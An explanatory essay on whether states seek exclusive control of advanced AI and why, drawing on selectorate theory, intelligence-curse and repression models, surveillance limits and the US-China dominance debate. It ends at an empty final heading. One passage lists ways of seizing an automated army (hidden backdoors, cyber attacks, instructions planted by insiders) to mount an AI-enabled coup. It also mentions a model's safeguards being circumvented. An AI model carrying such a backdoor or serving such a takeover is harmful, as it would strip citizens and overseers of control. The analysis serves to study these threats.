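# State control of advanced AI: whether governments seek it and what would motivate them

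## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

State control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's power to decide how companies build AI systems, when they release them and who may use them. Private companies do most of the leading work: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and a group of private and partly private firms in China. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, matters to governments because it can help with intelligence analysis, cyber operations, military planning and running an economy. Governments have responded with rules, contracts, public money and, in a few cases, plans to buy shares.

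Some writers argue that authoritarian states, and communist ones in particular, want much more than influence over AI. The strongest form of the argument is that advanced AI will become so useful that a business, an army or a ministry would suffer badly without it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off any customer, so whoever controls the company can decide who gets access. A ruler who stays in power by favouring supporters would want that power. The ruler would also want nobody else to have it, because the threat of a cut-off is empty if the victim can buy the same service elsewhere. The ruler could also use this power against foreign governments that depend on imported AI.

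That argument bundles three claims:

1. Governments want control of advanced AI.
2. They want exclusive control, meaning that one state decides who may use advanced AI and users have no other source to turn to.
3. They want it in order to reward allies and punish opponents.

Evidence for the first claim, that governments want control, does little to support the other two, about exclusivity and motive. A drug regulator controls which medicines reach pharmacies without wishing to be the only supplier, and a state that guards the design of a nuclear weapon wants exclusivity without planning to distribute the weapons as favours. The first claim is also the easiest to support. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites public investment or intervention in the United States, India, Europe, the Gulf states and China, and concludes that no serious state wants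 to depend entirely on private or foreign AI. If that is right, dictatorships and democracies differ little in wanting control, and the dispute is about exclusivity and motive.

A fairly direct test of whether a state seeks exclusive control of AI is whether it lets companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some companies publish theirs, and once such an open-weight model is on other people's computers, neither the company nor its government can withdraw access. A state that permits this has given up exclusive control of that model, though it may still hold back stronger ones.

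### What a government can control

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, argues that the word "nationalization" hides much of what is at stake. It focuses instead on who has custody of a system, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decisions. A fuller list has six items, any of which a government can control without the rest: ownership of the company, custody of the model weights, computing power, release decisions, terms of use, and the choice of users.

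Nationalization means that a government takes ownership of a company. Britain nationalized British Steel in July 2026, after the firm's Chinese owner moved to shut the blast furnaces at its Scunthorpe plant, as ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026) reported. The government had already taken control under emergency legislation in April 2025, according to the UK Government's *New legislation gives Government power to bring British Steel into public ownership*, and it ran the company for fifteen months before owning it.

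Soft nationalization is growing government control of AI companies through contracts, rules, access rights or small stakes, without full ownership. India may be heading this way. Its government gives AI developers public funds and computing power, and Kalash cites reports that it could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. The Cairo Review judges that soft nationalization has already begun in the United States. For China it prefers the term "state steering", because Beijing has so many other ways to direct private firms that it has less need to seize them.

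A count of shareholdings is a poor measure of who controls AI, because a state can also own shares without having control. In June 2026 President Trump was planning to discuss with AI companies giving Americans equity in firms such as OpenAI, then valued at $850 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have half. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for either idea. Kalash recommends putting any public stake in a separate fund with its voting rights capped or suspended, which would give the state a share of the profits but almost no say in the company.

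Custody of the weights matters more, because a government with its own copy no longer needs the company's permission to run the model. Control of computing power can take effect earlier, before a model exists. Training and running frontier models takes many specialized chips, so a state can favour some developers by allotting them publicly funded computers, or hold others back with export controls, which ban the transfer of a technology to foreigners or require a licence for it.

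Release decisions became contentious in 2026, when the United States government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review notes that Amazon's cloud division, which hosts AI models for customers, reportedly alerted the officials. Data centre owners may therefore share control over release with the developer and the state. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about terms of use rather than release, because the company refused to allow certain military uses.

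The sixth item, the choice of users, bears most directly on reward and punishment. Selective access means giving AI, or the chips it needs, to some people, firms or states and refusing it to others. On its own, it is weak evidence of motive. For example, Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the general public and supplied it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Its stated reason for this strict form of selective access was that the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, which has nothing to do with loyalty.

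### Four motives and what each predicts

People who call for state control or ownership of AI usually appeal to safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth, according to Adam Thierer, a critic of such calls, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Favouritism is unlikely to appear on that list, since a government that meant to use AI to punish its opponents would have good reason to give a different justification. Evidence of that motive has to come from the pattern of who gets what. Each of the four motives compared here would produce a different pattern if it acted alone.

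| Motive | Who gets access | What the state guards most closely | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding and punishing | Access follows political loyalty. It stops after a quarrel and resumes after a concession. | The list of users, and any rival source of supply | Opponents keep access on the same terms as supporters |
| Security against rivals and misuse | Access follows risk and capability: how likely the user is to attack, leak or misuse, and how powerful the model or chip is | Model weights, advanced chips and the release of dangerous models | Harmless users lose access, or risky friends receive it |
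| Survival of the regime | Most people may use approved models, and the same political limits bind loyal and disloyal users | What models produce about politics, and uses that help people organize | The state lets models without political limits circulate freely at home |
| Revenue or growth | Access follows ability to pay, and the state wants as many users as it can get | Shares, taxes, licence fees and the health of domestic firms | The state turns away paying customers who pose no risk |

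The first and third rows are easy to confuse. Rewarding supporters is a method, and a ruler may use it to serve the aim of staying in power, but an observer would still see a difference between the two. A rule that forbids every chatbot in the country to discuss a banned subject protects the regime but treats party members and dissidents alike. To reward and punish, the state must distinguish between these groups and serve them differently.

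Security and favouritism are harder to separate in foreign policy. A country's allies are usually both loyal to it and less likely to use its technology against it, so a decision to sell chips to an ally and refuse them to a rival fits both rows. Cases where loyalty and risk would lead to different decisions are more informative. If chips leak to a rival through a friendly country's ports and that country keeps its supply, loyalty seems to have counted for more than risk. Another such case would be a country that loses access after a vote at the United Nations, with no change in how it guards its data centres. The domestic equivalent would be an opposition party or critical newspaper that loses a service while a comparable loyal organization keeps it.

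Real governments will rarely fit one row. A finance ministry may want customers while an intelligence agency wants secrecy, and the policy may result from a bargain between them. If the pattern is mixed, the claim about reward and punishment would still explain part of what the state does, and researchers would then need to find out how large a part.

### Why intentions are hard to establish

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades, mostly in connection with war. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, takes the most pessimistic view, arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief drawn from the article, gives the reasons. In democracies as well as dictatorships, only a handful of people know the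 government's plans towards its main rivals, and they can lie about them. Aggressive states gain by looking peaceful, and even a peaceful state may benefit if others think it is aggressive. Historians, even with documents and hindsight, still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or dominance. A correct judgement of a state's intentions may also become outdated, because leaders are replaced or change their minds.

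Rosato's article drew critical letters, including those in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). He sets a demanding standard by asking whether one great power can be confident enough about another's intentions to stake its safety on them. Judging which of four motives best explains a pattern of policy requires less confidence, so partial evidence can help. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* accepts this lower standard and argues that outsiders can reach tentative conclusions if they compare what Chinese leaders say, what China builds and what it does.

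Public statements are an attractive source of evidence because governments produce so many of them. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, China's leader. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Pekingnology, the paper analyses the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". It concludes that China is a status quo power, concerned above all with the stability of its regime and looking inward more than outward.

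Gruffydd-Jones (2026) replied in *Correspondence* that such data show only "what China says it wants". Kang and colleagues had conceded that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argued that the words are at least what Beijing wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones holds that this still does not show what Beijing wants, because a government need not believe what it teaches. In a letter in the same exchange (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall make the narrower point that counting how often a term appears can miss important evidence. Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name overlooks.

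Official texts are decent evidence of a government's priorities because they tell thousands of officials what to work on. They are weaker evidence of its ultimate aims, partly because governments write them for several audiences at once and partly because they keep the wording loose. The Asan Forum gives the example of China's goal of "world-class forces" by the middle of the century, which could mean modern equipment, the ability to win a regional war against the United States, or a military that operates worldwide. China's leaders may not have decided which they mean. A phrase such as "controllable AI" is just as open to interpretation.

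A government's conduct is generally better evidence of its intentions than its words, provided that the conduct uses up resources or limits the government's later choices. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo explains in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) that governments with good or bad intentions could equally take an action that does neither, so it doesn't help an observer tell them apart. By this standard, a speech about sharing AI with poorer countries is weak evidence, and publishing a leading model's weights is stronger evidence because nobody can take them back. Conduct can also show that a statement was false. Xi promised in 2015 that China would not militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but satellite photographs soon showed that it was doing so.

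Even a costly act can fit several motives. The Asan Forum gives the example of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Some observers see it as a plan to gain influence across Europe and Asia, and Chinese discussions of it do include geopolitical aims. But the programme also gave work to state-owned builders that had too little to do at home, and some of the firms involved were pursuing profit. A state that exports cheap AI could likewise be seeking loyalty, customers, or both.

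Observers' expectations can also distort how they read the evidence. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American leaders judged the Soviet Union and how British leaders judged Nazi Germany. Leaders often interpreted evidence to fit their existing expectations, and those who already distrusted an adversary tended to explain away its gestures even when it made real sacrifices to reassure them. Something similar may be happening with AI. The Cairo Review describes Chinese analysts who take American companies' defence work as proof that Washington commands them, and American analysts who regard Chinese companies as effectively nationalized. The safeguard is to ask whether each act would look equally sinister if the other government had done it.

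Budgets, strategy papers and political quarrels are also much easier to find in Washington than in Beijing, where a small group makes the important decisions in private. This can bias the comparison in either direction. The United States may look more grasping because its disputes with companies reach the courts and the newspapers, or China may look more calculating because outsiders see the finished policy and none of the arguments behind it. A lack of leaked Chinese documents about using AI to punish opponents would prove very little.

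A theoretical model of how rulers keep power can show that favouritism in granting access to AI would be rational under certain conditions, such as a small circle of supporters and no rival supplier. This helps researchers decide where to look, but it cannot show that any actual ruler thinks this way. Researchers can then use statistical studies to check whether politically friendly countries or firms receive more access than others of similar wealth and risk. But governments judge risk partly by friendliness, so an apparent link between loyalty and access may instead reflect perceived risk.

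Researchers can also put the same questions to AI models from different countries and compare the answers. If a model avoids subjects that its home government dislikes, that suggests political control over content, which fits the regime-survival motive better than the others. This comparison does not show who may use the model. Surveys are even less direct evidence of a government's intentions, since they record what citizens or experts think. They are more useful for judging the limits a government faces, because a public that already wants the state to take charge of AI will resist less when it does, whatever the motive.

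## Why a ruler would want to decide who gets AI at home

Selectorate theory holds that leaders keep power by rewarding the people who could remove them. It predates today's AI, but it offers the clearest reason why a ruler might want to hand out access to AI as a favour. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents the theory mathematically, and the same four political scientists expanded on it in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

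The selectorate is everyone a ruler could draw supporters from, such as the voters in a mass democracy or the party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It may be nearly half the voters in one country and a few dozen generals and party leaders in another.

A ruler can win support with public goods, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, which the ruler can give to one person and withhold from another. State-granted monopolies and access to special shops during a shortage are private goods. Suppose a ruler has $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. Ten essential supporters would rather split the money and get $100 each, but a hundred would get only $10 each and would prefer the public good. With fifty supporters, the two options are worth the same. On this view,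 favouritism depends on how many people a ruler has to please, not on ideology.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research that groups paying supporters with repression and legitimation (efforts to make the public think well of the regime) as ways to hold power. The paper treats all three as practices that can also occur in democracies.

### The price of loyalty

A simplified model without public goods or personal ties shows how much a ruler must pay for loyalty. The ruler needs a coalition of W people, drawn from a selectorate of S people. In each period, the ruler has revenue R, pays the coalition a total of m and keeps the rest. Supporters' patience, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value next period's income compared with this period's.

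A challenger now tries to tempt one essential supporter away. The challenger can promise to spend all of R on a new coalition, but only once, because after taking power the challenger will pay no more than any other ruler. The new ruler will also choose a lasting coalition from the whole selectorate, and the defector's chance of a place in it is W/S. The supporter therefore compares two values:

- Loyalty brings m/W in every period, which is worth (m/W)/(1 − d).
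- Defection brings R/W now and, from the next period on, m/W with probability W/S. Together these are worth R/W + [d/(1 − d)] × (W/S) × (m/W).

The ruler pays just enough to make the two equal:

m = (1 − d)R / (1 − dW/S)

This is a special case of the equation in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and it applies to coalitions of up to about half the selectorate. With R = 100, S = 1,000 and d = 0.5, it gives these results:

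| Size of coalition | Total paid to supporters | Ruler keeps | Each supporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 5.0 |

A member of the coalition of ten receives almost forty times as much as a member of the coalition of 500, and has only a 1% chance of a place under the next ruler. Supporters stay loyal mainly because they fear losing what they have. The ruler can pay patient supporters even less. If d rises to 0.9, a ruler with a coalition of 100 keeps 89 instead of 47, because supporters value a secure income more relative to the challenger's single large payment.

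The ruler gains most from the first reduction, from 500 supporters to 100, which adds 14 to what the ruler keeps. The second, from 100 to 10, adds little more than 2. An elected leader who needs half the voters would therefore gain more from a smaller coalition than a dictator who already depends on a narrow circle, though dictators are better able to shrink theirs. If this reasoning is right, rulers in both kinds of government have a motive for favouritism, and elections and courts are what hold them back.

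The evidence for the theory is disputed. *The Logic of Political Survival* attributes most of the effects of democracy to the size of the winning coalition. Clarke and Stone (2008) argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the book's statistical method produces omitted variable bias, which arises when an analysis leaves out something related to both the supposed cause and the effect. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argues that members of small coalitions often have their own power through seniority or competence, and wouldn't lose everything if the ruler fell. Such people would cost more to keep loyal than the formula suggests.

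Time in office may matter too. In Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita's *Political Life Cycles*, a later extension of the theory, leaders who have ruled longer provide fewer benefits overall and a larger share of them as private goods.

### When AI does the work of officials and soldiers

Every ruler needs people to collect taxes, watch opponents and, in a crisis, use force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence restrains governments. Security forces can overthrow a government that antagonizes them, or stand aside while others do so, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that dictators would no longer have to rely on other people if AI loyal to them performed the main functions of the state. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition, the group whose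 support a ruler needs to stay in power, would shrink.

But somebody has to run the AI. Engineers who can alter the model, data centre managers and officials who hold the access codes could each disable the system or turn it against the ruler. The ruler therefore needs their support, which makes them part of the coalition.

Whether a smaller coalition leaves the ruler stronger depends on how easily the ruler can replace its members. Suppose the coalition falls from 500 people to ten, but only twenty people in the country have the skills and security clearance for the work. A defector's chance of a place under the next ruler is then one in two, the same as with 500 supporters out of 1,000. The ruler must again pay out 66.7 and keeps only 33.3. The gain from automation goes to the ten technicians, who get 6.7 each. A ruler who understood this would train many more operators than the system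 required.

AI that could maintain itself would reduce the need for operators, but it would bring other dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ways someone could take over an automated army, including cyber attacks, hidden backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders, any of which would make an AI-enabled coup easier. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that autonomous software cannot feel attached to a regime and does not respond to punishment as a person would. A ruler cannot use private goods to keep such a system obedient and has to trust its design, which usually means trusting its designers.

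The displaced officials would also have reasons to resist. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) argues that leaders want smaller coalitions, but that members usually oppose a purge because none of them can be sure of surviving it. A purge is most likely to succeed if it surprises them. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called a meeting of leading officials, announced a plot that was probably fictional and read out the names of 68 supposed conspirators. Guards removed them, and the regime later executed 22. Automating a ministry takes much longer, which gives its staff time to organize.

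AI might also help a ruler by creating a new elite to counter the old one. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that people who grow rich from AI through their relationship with the leader could become an alternative base of support. He points to China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and where the state has promoted favoured AI firms while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire adds that the extent of this is not yet known. A ruler can grant or withdraw permission to profit from AI even in a country where everyone is free to use it.

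### Access to AI as a private good

Access to a frontier model is a private good as long as people use the model through its maker's servers, because the company can cut off one customer, limit another to a weaker model and restore service whenever it likes. Access is also a more convenient favour than cash, because a ruler could threaten every month to end a subscription, but can't take back a bribe once it is spent.

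Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that leading AI companies could harm firms they disfavour by denying them critical applications, and could even impose the equivalent of a national strike on a country. A ruler who commanded the companies would have the same power. Carvalho presents the threat from companies as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario that depends on how difficult and expensive it is for competitors to catch up with the best models.

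Once a model's weights are openly released, a government can no longer cut people off from it by instructing one supplier, because users can run their own copies. The government could still ban the model or pressure the cloud companies that rent out the computers needed to run a large one, but it would then have to find and police many separate machines. If the government still controls a stronger model, someone cut off from it loses only the difference in quality between that model and the open one.

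A small addition to the formula shows why exclusivity matters to a ruler of this kind. Suppose that everyone outside the coalition has to do without AI and loses an amount h in each period as a result. A supporter who defects now risks losing AI as well as money, so the ruler can pay less:

m = [(1 − d)R − d(1 − W/S)Wh] / (1 − dW/S)

With a coalition of 100 and h = 0.1, the total payment falls from 52.6 to 47.9, and the ruler keeps 52.1 instead of 47.4. If a free model of similar quality appears, h drops to zero and the saving disappears.

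However, withholding AI from most of the country makes people poorer, so they pay less tax. In this example, 900 people each lose 0.1, or 90 in total. The ruler's advantage disappears once revenue falls from 100 to 90. If the losses come out of taxable income, a state that taxes that income at more than about 11% ends up worse off than if it had let everyone use AI.

A ruler could avoid most of this cost by letting nearly everyone use AI, keeping the power to revoke access, and cutting off only known opponents. The threat of losing access would deter people who fear that a challenge to the ruler might fail, a possibility that the simplified case leaves out. Wide use of AI in a country is therefore poor evidence against the reward-and-punish motive, and whether the government's opponents keep their accounts is better evidence.

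### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) raises the concern that AI could leave a government no longer needing most of its citizens. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to do less for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by taxes has a practical reason to provide schools, roads and hospitals, because healthy and educated workers produce more, while one funded by oil can neglect these services and still collect its revenue. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace workers would give states and companies the same incentive, with higher stakes because it could affect nearly every kind of work.

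Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had already worked out a version of this mechanism for oil and foreign aid. In their model, freedom of speech and assembly make the economy more productive, but they also help people organize a revolt. A leader facing a serious threat of revolution can expand these freedoms to reduce discontent or restrict them to make rebellion harder. Restricting them shrinks the economy, but a leader with oil money can bear that loss more easily. In their statistical tests, governments with such income were more likely to become authoritarian under revolutionary pressure.

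The model predicts that extra income reduces political freedoms under two conditions that discussions of AI often omit: the winning coalition is small, and the leader faces a credible threat of revolution. Without such a threat, extra income should leave political freedoms as they were. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it should therefore do the most damage in countries that are already autocratic and unstable, and less in established democracies.

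The comparison with oil has weaknesses. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that its contrast between Norway and the Congo does not show that good institutions alone saved Norway, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. The same reader thought it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop advancing before it became dangerous in itself. Another weakness is that an oil state can sell to foreigners who have jobs and money, but if AI put most people everywhere out of work, its owners would have to sell to governments and one another.

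Even if Drago and Laine are right, their argument explains why a government would neglect its people better than why it would favour some of them. A government that no longer needs its people has less reason to educate any of them, whatever their politics. It could spend its AI income on a loyal few, but the reason to expect that comes from selectorate theory.

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) formally models how automation could change a political system. The model's economy consists of workers and owners of capital, and either a person or a machine can do each task. Automation raises the owners' share of income, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed. Individual firms ignore this danger because each contributes so little to it. A state that acts for the owners as a group can limit automation, tax income to pay for public goods, or use repression.

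If the state can only limit automation, it keeps automation below the level that would maximize output, so that wages stay up and workers stay quiet. Redistribution allows more automation, but owners have to give up more as machines take over more tasks. Repression costs a fixed share of output however far automation goes, so it becomes more attractive as capital accumulates. In the model, the state eventually chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive. This result holds even when firms can also invent new tasks for workers. The state may choose repression even where redistribution would have produced faster growth, because it cares about the chance of losing everything.

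The model also covers countries that start as democracies. Once the stock of capital is large enough, owners prefer to overthrow the government if its highest feasible tax rate exceeds

1 − (1 − x)(1 − c)

where x is the chance of a successful revolt under repression and c is the share of output that repression costs. If x is 5% and c is 20%, the threshold is 24%, a rate that many democracies could reach. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper, which would lower the threshold further.

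These results apply to an imaginary country where owners can act together and a coup costs no more than the repression that follows it. Real governments have responded to similar pressures in different ways. The Mexican state used repression when miners feared that machines would displace them, whereas the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. The model also does not include selective access to AI, since repression falls on workers as a class. It supports the regime-survival motive for a capitalist regime.

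### Whether communism adds a motive

Communist parties have unusually good means of control. They command the army directly, place party organizations inside companies and often own the largest firms. Selectorate theory suggests that a mass party also helps the leader by supplying far more possible supporters than the leader needs. Under the tsars, senior government posts in Russia went to aristocrats. The communists opened them to people of any background, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. Stalin's subordinates therefore knew how easily he could replace them. In the worked example, a ruler who needs 100 supporters pays them 66.7 if 200 people are eligible and 52.6 if 1,000 are.

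But a dictator with a large nationalist party has the same advantage. A state that already controls jobs, housing and bank loans also gains less from controlling AI than one with few other ways to hurt its opponents. On this account, communism makes favouritism easier but doesn't make AI access more necessary to it.

Central planning is a better candidate for a distinctively communist motive. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planning office could gather the knowledge that prices combine, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, replied in the 1960s that computers could now balance supply and demand in place of the market. AI has revived Lange's argument, since it can process far more information than the computers of his day and can read reports and messages as well as figures. In 2016 Jack Ma,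 the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicted that abundant data would allow the planned economy to grow over the following decades.

A government that believed AI could make central planning work would want control of data and computing power, and it might distrust private companies that knew more about the economy than its planners did. It would have little reason to favour loyal users, because giving AI to a loyal but badly run factory would undermine the plan. In practice, though, officials who decide which factory gets what can always help their friends, so planning allows favouritism even if that isn't its purpose.

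Hayek's objection also still applies in a modified form. Faster computers do not help if factory managers conceal what they can produce to get easier targets. AI also improves the decisions of private firms, so a planned economy has to outperform a market that uses the same technology.

### What a ruler cannot see

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in the 1990s. The more people fear a ruler, the more carefully they hide their opinions, so a powerful ruler struggles to tell real supporters from frightened ones. This makes it hard to distribute AI according to loyalty, and the more valuable the access is, the more reason people have to fake their loyalty.

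Governments can use machine learning to search millions of messages for signs of discontent, but Eddie Yang concluded that such tools don't let a government learn what the public wants while silencing dissent. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), an article on the blog Crooked Timber, discusses Yang's research, which combined 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. If people leave their real opinions out of their posts, an algorithm trained on those posts has little data about what they think.

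In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) extend this objection to government as a whole. Democracies get corrections from elections, newspapers and protests, all of which autocracies suppress. An autocrat who relies on algorithms instead tends to get the regime's own assumptions back as numbers. For example, a system that learns from arrest records will flag the groups the police already suspect, and nobody can safely point out the mistake. Xi presented China's campaign against rural poverty as a success for data and AI, but later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics.

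Farrell and colleagues wrote shortly before chatbots came into wide use, and chatbots may weaken their case somewhat. People tell an AI assistant things about their health, debts and politics that they would not share on a public network. A state with access to those conversations could learn a great deal, at least until users heard that someone had lost a job over an unguarded question and began to hide their opinions there too. The objection also concerns how well a ruler would govern with AI, which is a separate question from what the ruler wants. A dictator may seek control of AI in the mistaken belief that it will reveal who is loyal.

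Whether an AI-based autocracy prospers could depend on how well its surveillance works. *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) simulates a regime that invests in digital surveillance. In the simulation, deep autocracy can coexist with rapid AI progress if surveillance is effective. If it is ineffective, harsher rule coincides with declining AI, output and welfare. Such a decline would be dangerous for the ruler because, as *Algorithmic A-Legality* explains, a government that bases its legitimacy on economic growth has no election result to justify its rule when growth fails.

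Even accurate systems for flagging threats make mistakes, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that rulers can only choose which kind. If they set a low threshold for suspicion, they punish harmless people and cause resentment, but if they set a high one, they miss real threats. According to the paper, China swings between tightening control and suddenly loosening it. Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 1,000 people in a population of a million are plotting against the government, and a system detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, about ten in every eleven people it flags are innocent.

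If a ruler uses access to AI as a reward, some of the innocent people who lose it through a computer error will be supporters. In selectorate theory, an incumbent has an advantage because they can guarantee supporters future benefits, while a challenger can offer only a chance of them. Supporters who might lose their access by mistake no longer have that guarantee, so the ruler would have to give them more to keep their support.

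## Why a state would want to keep advanced AI from other states

A ruler might ration AI at home to keep supporters loyal, but the usual argument for withholding it from other countries is military: the first state with far better AI than any other could dominate the rest, so no state can safely let a rival get there first. Americans have done much to develop this argument, and they apply it mainly to China.

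### How a lead in AI could become dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In his view, a state that had it could run billions of automated scientists and engineers and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so each year of lead would be worth more than ten years of ordinary research. He compares such a lead to the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The two armies were of similar size, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

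He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile it fired. If AI began improving itself very quickly, a lead of only a few months might be enough.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, shares much of this view. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. A state that controlled it might attack the satellites that detect missile launches, or manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. It might also use surveillance and propaganda to take over another country so gradually that there was never a clear moment to threaten nuclear retaliation. Amodei accepts that none of this may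 be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The argument depends on the lead lasting. Amodei fears the lead would grow, because each generation of AI can help design the next. But followers can copy the leader's work. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal key algorithms or model weights unless American laboratories improved their security. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says Chinese companies imitate American models by harvesting their output, and estimates the American lead at several months or more. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says less advanced countries can easily adapt new AI tools for the battlefield.

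Military power also requires factories, metals and time for testing. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would soon do the building, but if that took several years, rivals would have time to respond. Analysis by RAND, an American research organization, suggests that countries that don't develop advanced AI first could still pull ahead later if they were better at withstanding the disruption AI causes.

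The American government has not always acted as though a lead of a few months would be decisive. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

### What the argument assumes about China

The dominance argument would apply to any rival, friendly or hostile. Supporters who single out China also need some view of what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superior AI.

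In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), the political scientist Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, call AI an "existential priority" for the Chinese Communist Party because the Party has to govern 1.4 billion people and keep the loyalty of about ninety million members. They compare Xi Jinping's problem with Amazon's, since both need to learn what a huge, scattered membership wants, catch rule-breakers and spot rivals early. Amazon already uses AI for much of this.

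| Source | What it asserts about the Party | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Its intentions are unknown, but it might use superintelligence for conquest and permanent rule | Mass deaths under Mao, the detention of Uyghurs, the crackdown in Hong Kong, censorship, threats against Taiwan |
| Amodei | It has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarian rule | AI surveillance, including of Uyghurs, suspected propaganda through TikTok, exports of surveillance technology |
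| Anthropic | It is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power | Tens of billions of dollars of state investment, military plans for AI, the army's purchases of Chinese models |
| Allison and Schmidt | It needs AI to keep control at home | Xi's targets for AI up to 2030, his choice of five favoured companies, the release of citizens' photographs to facial recognition firms |

Most of this evidence concerns repression inside China. It supports the regime-survival motive, but many governments that imprison their critics never try to dominate other countries. The threats against Taiwan are more relevant, but they do not establish how far Beijing's ambitions extend, because it regards Taiwan as its own territory. Military spending on AI shows that China wants a strong army, as the United States does. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Party recognised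 the importance of human-level AI, which implies he did not think it had yet. None of the four sources gives direct evidence that Beijing wants to be the world's only supplier of advanced AI or to grant access as a favour.

The most explicit such plan in this literature is the "entente strategy" that Amodei, an American, proposes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would block its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Adversaries would become so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. In his 2026 version, members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, to make membership attractive and exclusion damaging.

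If the head of a Chinese AI company had published this plan, American analysts would probably cite it as evidence that Beijing meant to reward its friends and punish its opponents. The plan differs from the favouritism of selectorate theory in that its conditions are public and include a ban on AI-powered repression, and Amodei hopes that every country will eventually qualify. He also ranks democracies that are competitive in AI as the second most worrying group, after the Chinese Communist Party, because their governments could turn AI on their own citizens. He speaks for a company rather than a government, and that company competes with Chinese developers and would gain from restrictions on them. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and would harm American security.

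### A game between two states

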